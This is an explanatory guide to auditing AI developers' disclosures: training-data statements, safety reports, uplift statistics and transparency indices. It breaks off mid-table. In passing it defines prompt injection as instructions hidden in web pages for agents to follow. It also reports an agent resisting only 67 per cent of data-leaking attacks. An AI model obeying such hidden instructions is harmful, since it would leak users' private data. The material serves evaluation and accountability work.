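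Some statements also describe the model's answers instead of the data. OpenAI tells users that they can ask it to remove certain personal information "from ChatGPT responses". Anthropic, in a passage that Goodwin quotes, describes techniques to "minimize the amount of personal information included in model outputs". Both measures may help people whose details a chatbot might repeat, but neither shows what the training data contains, so an auditor should not count them as answers to questions about the data.

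Qualifying phrases can weaken a company's statement about its process. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should leave alone. Anthropic writes in its European summary that its crawler respects these instructions "where appropriate", but does not explain when it would be inappropriate. OpenAI writes that its crawler is "designed to respect" them, which describes the intended behavior but not how often the crawler follows the instructions.

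Process descriptions are more useful when a reader can check part of them. OpenAI writes that it consults a US government list of piracy sites, which anyone can look up, when it decides which websites to exclude. But it calls the list "a signal", so it has not promised to exclude every site on it. It could have written, "We excluded every site on the 2025 list."

### The three California statements compared

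Anthropic's statement is the most detailed of the three. Anthropic answers the law's questions one by one and discloses that it gathers public web content with a general-purpose crawler. Google's statement is about as brief as OpenAI's, which does not explain how the company gets public data. According to Goodwin, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified a single dataset. The Google wording quoted in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* names none either. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) likewise criticizes OpenAI's statement because copyright holders cannot tell from it whether the company used their work.

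Much of the extra length in Anthropic's statement is reassurance. For example, the company adds that it does not use aggregate consumer information to identify or target individuals. That may be useful, but the question was whether the data contained such information.

Johnston tried an informal experiment that other auditors could copy. He gave Claude the text of the law and asked it to write a deliberately vague disclosure for a hypothetical AI company that followed industry practice. The results resembled Anthropic's real statement, and some phrases were nearly identical. He doesn't report how many drafts he made, and Claude might have seen the real statement, so this is weak evidence about how Anthropic wrote it. He also ran the real statement through an AI detector, which classified all of it as machine-written, but a machine can write an accurate statement if somebody gives it the facts.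 The experiment is more useful as a test for boilerplate, because text that a writer could produce from the law alone, knowing nothing about the company, contains no information about that company.

### Where a specific answer is practicable

Companies sometimes give a vague answer in one document and a precise one in another, so the missing details are evidently not too secret to publish. OpenAI's California statement names no datasets, but its European summary for GPT-6 Astra names Common Crawl. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 dates its crawler's data collection to March 2024 through July 2026 and lists "acquired physical texts" as a source. Johnston had noticed that Anthropic's California statement left out scanned books, even though the company was known to have bought and scanned large numbers of them.

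The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, has gone much further. In 2024 it published Dolma, the dataset behind its OLMo language model, along with a paper on how it was made. The paper gives the number of documents and tokens from each source. Roughly four-fifths of the approximately three trillion tokens came from Common Crawl, and most of the rest were computer code. Smaller shares came from Reddit, scientific papers, Wikipedia and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. The institute described its filters and the reasons for them. It also identified the Common Crawl snapshots it used, a detail that AIAL found most companies leave out of their European summaries. Because the institute released the data, writers can search it for their own work.

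The Dolma paper also partly answers Orr's objection that knowing what is in a dataset gives little insight into why it is there, because it explains each filter as well as listing the sources.

Dolma shows that a developer with far fewer resources than Google can keep records of the sources, sizes and dates of its training data. It doesn't prove that OpenAI or Google could publish everything. Dolma's developer is a non-profit that gives its models away, so it has no commercial recipe to protect and is a less attractive target for a lawsuit. Licensed archives and users' conversations can't be posted online. Dolma also contains many copyrighted web pages, so its openness doesn't settle the question of permission.

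Goodwin calls a developer's choice, mixture and cleaning of data its "secret recipe", but Open Future suspects that all the large developers start from much the same public web data. In that case, a competitor would learn almost nothing from a list of the main websites. The think tank has no access to the companies' data and offers this as a plausible explanation for their reluctance. If it is right, the valuable secrets are more likely to be the exact proportions, the filters and the data that companies commission from specialists. A company could protect all of these and still name its large public datasets and give rough shares and collection periods.

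## How model cards and safety reports are worded

Safety reports usually contain many more figures than statements about training data do. Readers can still finish a safety report without knowing how dangerous the model is, because a safety claim is an argument with several steps, and vague wording at one step can leave the conclusion unsupported.

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot is safe to release because it wouldn't help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. The company has to test the chatbot, report the result, compare it with a threshold, show that its safeguards work and explain its decision. The invented statements below are detailed enough for a reader to follow the argument from one step to the next.

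| Step | A statement that a reader could check |
|---|---|
| Test | "We put 200 questions about failed virology experiments to the released model, with its safeguards switched off." |
| Result | "It answered 45 per cent correctly. Thirty virologists who took the same test averaged 30 per cent." |
| Threshold | "Our framework requires extra safeguards for any model that beats the virologists' average." |
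| Safeguard | "We added a filter. Hired testers wrote 1,000 harmful questions to get past it, and 30 got through." |
| Decision | "Our framework allows release if no more than 5 per cent get through, so we released the model on 3 March." |

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The stronger ones let an outsider reconstruct how the company got from a measurement to a release, while the weaker ones gave a polished conclusion without stating the rule used to reach it. This is one researcher's close reading, but anyone can repeat it using the same documents.

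### Tests and scores

Some companies name a test without describing it. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave results for a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers can't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for planning. A high score might mean that the model knows what is in an encyclopedia, or that it could guide someone through a weapons programme. One sample question, with the sensitive words removed, would have helped a great deal. Reed and colleagues found no sample question in any of the three reports they studied, on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

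Descriptions are often even less detailed for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models and found that 75.2 per cent had safety-specific fields. Many safety sections contained only warnings such as "may generate harmful content", which is true of practically every language model, and didn't describe any tests. The percentage therefore doesn't measure how many developers tested for safety.

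Readers also need something to compare a score with. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology and chemistry results only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. The comparison with experts is imperfect, because they had taken a harder version of the virology test, but readers can learn much more about danger from it than from a comparison with earlier models.

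The format of a test can hide progress too. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct choice per question. The test asks how to fix problems in laboratory work. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran its recommended version, in which a model must select every correct choice, and o3 scored 44 per cent against o1's 35. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so there is no sign of concealment. But anyone who relied on the report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

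xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, includes human scores. The model got 54 per cent on the virology test and the humans got 22. Human scores also help readers catch mistakes. xAI writes that the model did worse than humans on a test about planning gene-cloning experiments, but its own table gives the model 67 per cent and the humans 60.

Four months and two model cards later, the company dropped the comparison. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published under xAI's new trading name, SpaceXAI, reports a virology score of 67.4 per cent without a human score, though the company evidently had one it could have used.

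### "No significant uplift"

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI brought in experts from the company Signature Science to see whether the underlying model could help design new biological weapons. The experts "did not find significant uplift". Uplift is the extra help that a model gives someone beyond what they could get from existing resources, such as a search engine. OpenAI doesn't state how many experts took part or how much uplift would have counted as significant.

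The word "significant" is ambiguous. In ordinary English it means large or important, but in statistics it describes an effect that chance alone would rarely produce. A small study can easily miss a large effect, so "no significant uplift" may only mean that the company tested too few people.

Suppose a company recruits 40 people with no laboratory training and asks them to write a plan for growing a harmless virus. Half use the company's chatbot and half use only a search engine. Experts judge that 6 of the 20 chatbot users wrote a workable plan, compared with 4 of the 20 search engine users. The company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards if a model raises the success rate by 20 percentage points or more.

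The success rates are 30 and 20 per cent, so the measured uplift is 10 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance if the company repeated the study, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 20) ≈ 0.136, or 13.6 points

The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, is

10 ± 1.96 × 13.6, or about −17 to +37 points

The interval includes zero, so the company can truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift". But it also includes the 20-point uplift that the company itself considers dangerous, and values nearly twice as high. (A formula better suited to small groups gives −17 to +35, which leads to the same conclusion.) An informative sentence would be, "Uplift was 10 points, with an interval from −17 to +37, so we could not exclude our 20-point limit."

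If the success rates stayed the same, the company would need about 143 people in each group to bring the top of the interval below 20 points. If both groups had succeeded 20 per cent of the time, 31 people in each would have been enough. A reader therefore needs the margin, the group sizes and both success rates to judge a claim of no uplift.

Some model cards report results from small samples. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks in which it might share sensitive data by mistake, and reported "8 / 8 tests passed". If the eight were a random sample of such tasks, the exact 95 per cent interval for the failure rate would run from 0 to 37 per cent. An agent that failed three times in ten would still pass all eight about 6 per cent of the time. Readers can calculate this because OpenAI printed the count, which "passed all our tests" would have left out.

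Loose use of "significant" can also overstate a danger. In the same card, OpenAI writes that ChatGPT agent "significantly outperformed" o3 on ten difficult biology questions, answering four correctly against o3's average of 1.5. The confidence interval for four out of ten runs from 12 to 74 per cent, which includes o3's 15 per cent. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which made it easier for any other model to look better.

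### Thresholds

In the Grok 4.6 model card, SpaceXAI writes that the model scores "below the FAIF safety thresholds", set under the company's safety framework, on dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. The card doesn't give the thresholds, so readers can't see how far below them the model scored. SpaceXAI also writes that the scores indicate "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". This doesn't cover untrained people, whom many safety researchers worry about. OpenAI, for example, sets its "High" threshold at meaningful help for a novice.

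Other companies compare a new model with an old one instead of with a fixed threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20, with its safeguards, did "not pose significantly more risk than prior generations of models". Such a comparison can be informative if the company has thoroughly tested the older model and published the results, but it is a poor substitute for a threshold because small increases add up. If each generation were 10 per cent riskier than the last, a company might call every increase insignificant, yet the eighth model would be about twice as risky as the first.

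OpenAI recognised this problem in the ChatGPT agent card, writing that each recent gain in biological capability might look minor but several together could carry a model over the threshold. It therefore treated the product as High capability and turned on the matching safeguards.

Google uses fixed levels, but a reader may need several documents to understand them. The model card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model had not reached any "critical capability level". A separate document, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (named after the company's Frontier Safety Framework), defines these as levels at which a model "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" if nobody adds safeguards. Google also has lower alert thresholds. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archive page with commentary, Google disclosed that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking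 but not the critical level. Reporting both results gives readers a rough idea of how close the model is to the critical level, which they could not tell from "not reached" alone.

### "Cannot rule out"

Anthropic wrote in its Claude 4 card that it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 definitively crossed its threshold for weapons risks, but could not rule it out. This wording gives no probability, and it would be true whether the model had narrowly failed several good tests or the tests were too weak to show anything.

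The wording does help readers understand what Anthropic did, though. As Samadi explains, the company set one level of evidence that would rule the danger out and another that would rule it in. Claude Opus 4 fell between them, so Anthropic applied the stricter protections. OpenAI similarly took precautions with ChatGPT agent, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

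An auditor should check what a company does in response to its stated uncertainty. A vague phrase is more credible when the company admits doubt and takes on extra cost than when it uses doubt to justify doing nothing. Even so, Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports they examined gave concrete conditions that would have proved the company's conclusions wrong.

### Safeguards and the decision to release

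xAI states that it released Grok 4.20 with "safeguards appropriate for its capability threshold, such as refusal training". The word "appropriate" assumes what the company needs to show. The card also has the sentence that the input filter refuses "almost all direct requests" for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, without a figure. People who want to misuse a model quickly learn to ask indirectly, so the word "direct" matters.

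The same card is more precise elsewhere. On AgentHarm, a test that asks a model to carry out crimes such as fraud, Grok 4.20 complied 30 per cent of the time. xAI describes this as refusing "most requests", which is true, but many readers would assume a lower compliance rate.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) advertises the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". Better calibration could mean that the model helps fewer criminals, refuses fewer harmless questions, or both. A company could loosen its safeguards and still call them better calibrated.

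OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent did worse than an earlier agent based on o3 at refusing high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts. ChatGPT agent refused 89 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the earlier agent.

A good recent example of a result that affected a release also comes from OpenAI. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for hacking, and slowed development while it strengthened its protections. Readers can trace the decision back to the test, but the account doesn't prove that the new protections were sufficient.

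### Which model did they test?

Developers keep changing a model until its release and often afterwards, so a test result may apply to a version that the public never uses. xAI gave outside evaluators an "early version of the checkpoint" of Grok 4.20 (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training). The model card doesn't explain how that version differed from the released one.

Sometimes the model changes in the middle of a test. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently stopped running long chains of searches and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores fell below o3's on two sets of questions. OpenAI reported this, so readers know not to treat the lower scores as a sign of safety.

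A report also has to make clear whether safeguards were on during testing. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a company can make a model look less dangerous by reporting only results with the safeguards on, because someone may later find a way around them. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 is clearer than many on this point. The company ran its hacking and biology tests without the normal safeguards and measured refusals separately.

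A plain sentence can remove doubt about which version of a model a company tested. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same version it released.

Dated lists of corrections also help if they are specific. When Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.8 card, it printed both the old and the new wording. SpaceXAI revised the Grok 4.6 card five days after publication and noted that it had "corrected eval results" on four tests, including one on self-harm, but didn't give the old figures. Readers who hadn't saved the first version couldn't tell from the list whether the corrections made the model look safer or more dangerous.

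### Unnamed outside evaluators

Companies often support their claims by mentioning outside testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reports that system cards frequently mention these testers only in general terms and give few details of their methods. Some cards don't name them. According to the paper, Google DeepMind often refers to outside assessment but usually doesn't name the assessors, and it is usually unclear whether they may discuss their work. Readers can't ask unnamed testers what they found or whether they agree with the company's summary.

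The paper does not count how many cards have this fault, and it draws on its authors' experience where published sources are lacking. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. They would benefit if companies relied more on outside audits, but they have also seen from the inside how the testing works.

Later cards still support the finding. SpaceXAI thanks 14 evaluation partners by name in the Grok 4.6 card, but credits only one of them, Scale AI, with a safety test. The rest helped measure skills such as coding, engineering and office work. The company also gave a version of the model without safeguards to unnamed "third-party evaluators", who "corroborated" its findings on hacking. That statement would be true whether they repeated every test or only tried the model briefly.

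The ChatGPT agent card describes outside testing well for biology and poorly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the agent to follow. For biology, OpenAI names SecureBio and reports that eight of its staff took part, including two virologists with six and ten years of laboratory experience who spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous answers. It also reports SecureBio's conclusion that the agent had some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user. For prompt injection, OpenAI identifies the testers only as "several organizations focused on cybersecurity testing".

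### Late, missing and narrowed reports

In the spring and summer of 2025, four companies released important models whose safety reports were late, missing or thin, or whose test scores came from a different version of the model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the release experimental and promised a card when the model became generally available. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the lack of a card appeared to break pledges Google had made to the US government and at international summits. When asked, Google did not say whether government safety institutes in Britain and the United States had tested the model. It published a short card in mid-April and told Fortune that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". The fuller Gemini 2.5 Pro report, which did not include human scores, came out on 27 June.

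OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report, explaining that it was "not a frontier model". The phrase has no fixed meaning and could mean that the model was weaker than OpenAI's best, weaker than the industry's best, or below some internal limit. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o, for which it had published a system card. The explanation may be reasonable, since OpenAI already had a stronger model, but it lets the company decide which releases need a report.

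Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and advertised a high rank for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Its announcement labelled the version experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. Fortune reported that safety experts criticised the Llama 4 model card, which was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

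xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Eight days later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had published no system card, though it claimed to have tested the model internally. That claim doesn't explain why there was no report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release.

All four companies have since published more. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google issued a short model card, the separate safety-framework report and a supplement on its test methods. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has published a summary, *Safety overview*, that links to a full system card. Many of the summary's claims are comparisons with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

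Meta's report on its Muse Spark model is the most expansive of the eight documents Samadi compared. Meta disclosed that the model probably reached its high-risk category for chemistry and biology before Meta added safeguards, and argued that the safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable. The report describes what the model can do separately from what the finished product will do, so readers can see that Meta's argument depends on the safeguards.

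xAI published xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on 17 November, the day it released the model. It described its safety testing as "largely similar" to Grok 4's, so a reader has to compare the two cards to learn what had changed. The later Grok 4.6 card is much longer, but its first 20 or so pages of results are mostly about coding, office work and engineering. On an undated page, xAI's *Trust & Safety*, the company promises detailed model cards "for each of our frontier models". As GPT-4.1 showed, a company can narrow that promise by deciding that a model isn't a frontier model.

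### What would help an attacker

The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold other information besides dangerous questions and answers. OpenAI also left out the prompt-injection attacks its testers used, and the changes it made in response, to avoid giving future attackers a "roadmap".

That reason doesn't cover most of the gaps described above, such as the number of questions, the margin that counts as significant or the name of the organisation that ran the test. It also seems a weak reason to withhold human scores. These can reveal that a model outperforms experts, but companies already publish the model's own scores and boast about similar results in other subjects. Brundage and colleagues accept that some information is too hazardous to publish, but argue that this falls far short of explaining all the gaps.

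Some cases are less clear-cut, such as a detailed table of failure rates, which could show attackers where a safeguard is weakest. OpenAI took this risk when it disclosed that ChatGPT agent had resisted only 67 per cent of one type of attack designed to make it fetch and leak private data. The risk was small because the figure covers the model alone, without its surrounding monitors and filters, and because naming a broad type of attack helps attackers less than giving them a working example.

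Companies can also describe a dangerous test without giving instructions. The ChatGPT agent card includes a task that, if completed, would let a malicious person evade an established control and obtain a disease-causing organism. OpenAI reports that the agent partly succeeded and avoided an error that had stopped earlier models, but it doesn't name the control or the error. Readers learn that there is a problem and roughly how serious it is, but not how to exploit it.

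When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The statement would need to name the body and specify what it saw, or it would be as vague as the references to anonymous testers in existing cards. The body would also need to be independent in practice. Brundage and colleagues note that outside evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access, and sometimes for money.

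## Scoring a disclosure against a checklist

Two people closely reading the same safety report may pick out different weak sentences, and both may miss a subject that the company left out. A checklist helps with both problems. The auditor writes the questions, called indicators, before opening the document, and anyone else can apply the same questions to it and compare results.

### The procedure

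The auditor starts by choosing a reader and that reader's question. A novelist may want to know whether a company trained its model on her books, while a biosecurity specialist may want to know how hard the virology test was. A document can answer the specialist's question well without addressing the novelist's, so a score means little unless the auditor says which reader it is for.

The next step is to write the indicators. Each should be a single question that a stranger could apply. For the novelist, one might be "Does the company name every collection of books it used, or state that it used none?" A company can easily satisfy a broad question with an empty sentence. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their reporting standard, STREAM, they rejected prompts such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?" and asked instead whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key.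 More indicators catch more detail but take longer to score. One framework for the European Union's training-data summaries has 242.

The auditor then sets the minimum specificity for each indicator before anyone reads the document, because someone who has read it may be tempted to lower the standard to match what the company wrote. If the minimum for the novelist's indicator is a list of names or a flat denial, OpenAI's phrase "data that we partner with third parties to access" scores zero, however forthcoming it sounds. Silence, a vague answer and an open refusal all score zero too, but recording them under separate codes is useful because an open refusal at least shows the reader that something is missing.

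The search should cover the model card, system card, safety framework, privacy policy, help pages and legal statements. Scorers should save a dated copy of each because companies revise them. AI can help with the search. For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues searched for six companies' disclosures both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found extra information for 13 indicators per company but missed information that people had found for 8. It also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, so the researchers still had to check everything.

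Two people score the documents separately, copying out the passage that supports each point. They should calculate how often they agreed before discussing the scores, because discussion hides which indicators were hard to apply. They then settle their differences by consensus or bring in a third person.

Finally, the company sees the draft scores and can reply. Companies use these replies to point out overlooked documents and unfair readings, but also to publish new information. An auditor should therefore publish the scores before and after the reply, and note which changes came from text that existed before the reply.

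### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known audit of this kind has appeared three times since 2023. The 2025 edition has 100 indicators worth one point each. 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, its tests and its release, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what earns the point and an example of a sufficient answer.

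Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter in 2025. For example, earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. The researchers came to think that a phrase as broad as "text generation" was not useful, so a company now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

They also made some demands easier to meet. Because companies had disclosed nothing on several topics, the researchers asked for only the five largest data sources by volume instead of every source. For licensed data, only IBM named its five largest. The limit is a sensible compromise for most readers, but it may not help the novelist, because a collection of pirated books could easily fall outside a company's top five.

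The team contacted 23 companies in spring 2025. Seven wrote their own reports, answering each indicator. Others declined, including one that did not regard itself as an AI developer and one whose staff were too busy. The team wrote reports for six important companies that had not sent one. Two people then scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. During the reply stage, companies clarified or corrected their answers to 18.9 indicators on average, and the average score rose by 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19.

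| Company | Score out of 100 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team |
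| xAI | 14 | Index team |

The published mean is 40.69, which only the scores in the paper's table produce. One passage gives lower scores than the table for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28).

Because every indicator counts equally, a company can score well while leaving out important information. Publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did, earns the same point as naming the main sources of training data. On average, companies earned 27 per cent of the points for data, labour and computing power, and 49 per cent of the points for what happens after release. A company could match AI21 Labs' score of 66 without disclosing anything about how it built its model. For answering a particular question, the relevant indicators are therefore a better guide than the total.

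A company's reasons for refusing to disclose are also informative. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 indicators, that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive position. Google declined to answer 30, but for some it gave a reason specific to the question, such as the lack of an industry standard for measuring environmental impact. A reader can dispute a specific reason like this more easily than Anthropic's, which could be given for any question.

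### Did companies become less open in 2025?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, lists this as its first finding, "Companies score worse this year." The two averages are not directly comparable, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers reworked 36 and added 55 new ones.

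The list of companies also changed, which accounts for most of the 17-point fall. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged more than 60.

Even the drop of about six points is largely due to Mistral, which fell by 37 points. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship model changed from one that anyone could download to one that it kept private. The average for the other eight companies fell by about two points. Among them, large gains by IBM and Writer slightly outweighed large losses by Meta and OpenAI, but the other four each lost a few points.

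Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs reported the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. The indicators for these disclosures were the same in both years, so they are better evidence of the decline than the average score.

### Why companies that write their own reports score higher

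The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. One of the two explanations Wan and colleagues give is that a company can publish facts no outsider could have found. For 20 of the 34 indicators on data, labour and computing power, only companies that had written their own reports scored.

The second is that companies willing to write reports may be more open anyway. The researchers tested this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as the model's code or its terms of use. Companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 out of 6 and the others 3.5. This gap is smaller than the one in total scores, which suggests that general openness explains only part of the difference. The evidence is weak because it covers only 13 companies and six indicators.

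Either way, the score partly measures how much effort a company put into dealing with the researchers. This may be fine, because the index team publishes the reports, which makes the new information available to everyone. But it makes a ranking hard to interpret. Anthropic, which sent no report but did respond to its draft scores, ranked above Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all wrote reports. Anthropic might have scored higher if it had written one.

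Participation is also falling. According to Stanford CRFM, 74 per cent of the companies its team contacted in 2024 submitted reports, compared with 30 per cent in 2025. If that continues, the index will increasingly measure what outsiders can find.

### Scoring a single test with STREAM

STREAM is much narrower than the index. McCaslin and colleagues designed it for chemical and biological tests in which a model answers a fixed set of questions, and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the danger the test concerns, how its designers built and graded it, how testers drew out the model's best performance, the results, the comparison with humans and the conclusions. Some apply only to tests with human graders and others only to tests with automated ones.

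A disclosure earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and one point for meeting the fuller standard. For example, a report meets the minimum on uncertainty if it gives a confidence interval and states its confidence level, such as 95 per cent. To get the full point, it must also state how many times the testers ran the test.

The information has to be in the safety report itself, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. If a test's designers have published human scores elsewhere and the company leaves them out of its report, the company gets no credit for them. There is an exception for sensitive details if the report includes an independent body's statement about them.

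OpenAI's virology test of its o3 model is a good case to practice on because Reed and colleagues audited the April 2025 report that included it. The table applies five of the criteria to what they found.

| What STREAM requires | What the o3 report gives | Minimum met? | What full credit would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| An example question and answer | None | No | Whether the example is typical of the test |
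| The format of the answers | Multiple choice, one correct answer per question | Yes | Any departure from the designer's recommended method, with a reason |
| A representative score | 59 per cent | Yes | Why the company chose that statistic |
| A measure of uncertainty | No labelled confidence interval | No | The number of runs |
| Human scores | A human score for comparison | Yes | The uncertainty of the human score, and any differences between the two tests |

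The report meets the minimum on three of the five. Two raters could disagree on the second row, because SecureBio recommended its harder format only after the report came out. A strict rater would withhold full credit because the report doesn't mention departing from the recommended format, while a lenient one would give it because the recommendation didn't exist yet. Auditors can avoid this dispute by agreeing beforehand to judge a document by what its writers could have known when they published it.

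SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 does worse on the last row. It omits the human virology score that appeared in the Grok 4.20 card, and under the single-document rule the earlier card doesn't count. A card without human scores can still earn some credit by explaining why they are missing or giving another way to interpret the result, since STREAM scores the explanation and the alternative separately.

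Reed and colleagues audited every chemical and biological test of this type in three reports from spring 2025. On each report's best-documented test, OpenAI's o3 report met at least the minimum on 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic's Claude 4 report on 11 of 23, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report on 5 of 19. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports met the minimum. On the virology test, Google labelled its confidence intervals but omitted human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each company could have improved its report by including the kinds of details a rival had already published, which weakens any claim that those details were too sensitive or too costly to include.

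Reed and colleagues used a method close to the procedure described above. Two analysts scored most tests separately, all three researchers met to settle differences, and the companies' safety teams saw the results before publication. For Google's report, only one analyst did the first round because time was short. They also accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements.

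### Following the links with ES-Trace

The single-document rule suits an auditor who wants to know whether a report is good, but finding out whether a company has disclosed something anywhere requires looking beyond that document. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) measured how much difference this makes by auditing 26 models that can write code, from 10 publishers, on 20 ethical sourcing topics such as consent, licensing, workers' pay and energy use.

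For each topic, they asked five yes-or-no questions about a document, each harder to satisfy than the one before. The score is the number of yeses before the first no. The table applies the scale to invented statements about the people who label a company's data.

| Score | What the document must do | Invented statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | (no mention of pay) |
| 1 | Mention the topic | "We believe in fair pay." |
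| 2 | Go beyond asserting it | "We set minimum rates for the people who label our data." |
| 3 | Specify who or what | "Our contractor in Nairobi pays its labellers at least 600 shillings an hour." |
| 4 | Let an outsider identify it | "Our contractor, Acacia Data of Nairobi, pays its labellers at least 600 shillings an hour." |
| 5 | Point to something an outsider can check | The same statement, with a link to the contractor's published pay audit |

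An auditor can use this scale to set a minimum level of specificity for almost any indicator. For the novelist, "we used some books" would score a 2, and naming the collection would score a 4.

Xu and colleagues first scored the model cards alone. The mean was 1.77 out of 5, and 55 per cent of the combinations of model and topic had no evidence. They then added documents that the cards or the models' web pages linked to, such as technical papers, dataset cards and code repositories. The mean rose to 2.82, and the share with no evidence fell to 34 per cent. Most of the improvement came from links in the standard fields of the web pages, which software can follow.

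A narrow search can easily mark disclosed information as missing. A tool that builds inventories of AI systems found the technical paper for OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, but reported the model's energy consumption as missing because it had recorded that the paper existed without reading it. The paper gives a figure of 131 megawatt-hours for the main training run.

The wider search also changed the apparent trend. Xu and colleagues compared successive releases in the same model family and counted large changes in disclosure. They found 14 declines and 7 improvements in the model cards alone, but 7 declines and 16 improvements when they included the linked documents. Some companies had evidently moved information from the card to the linked documents.

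A linked document may describe a different model or only an underlying technique. For example, a tag on the page for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 leads to a paper about a technique behind the model. The auditor has to check which model and version a document covers before giving credit for it. Even with every linked document included, 85 per cent of the models had no evidence on working conditions and 73 per cent had none on fair wages.

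### Measuring agreement between raters

Two people scoring the same document will sometimes agree by luck, so 80 per cent agreement on the indicators can make a checklist look more reliable than it is. Auditors therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce.

Suppose two raters score 50 indicators with these results:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
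|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: yes** | 20 | 5 |
| **Rater A: no** | 5 | 20 |

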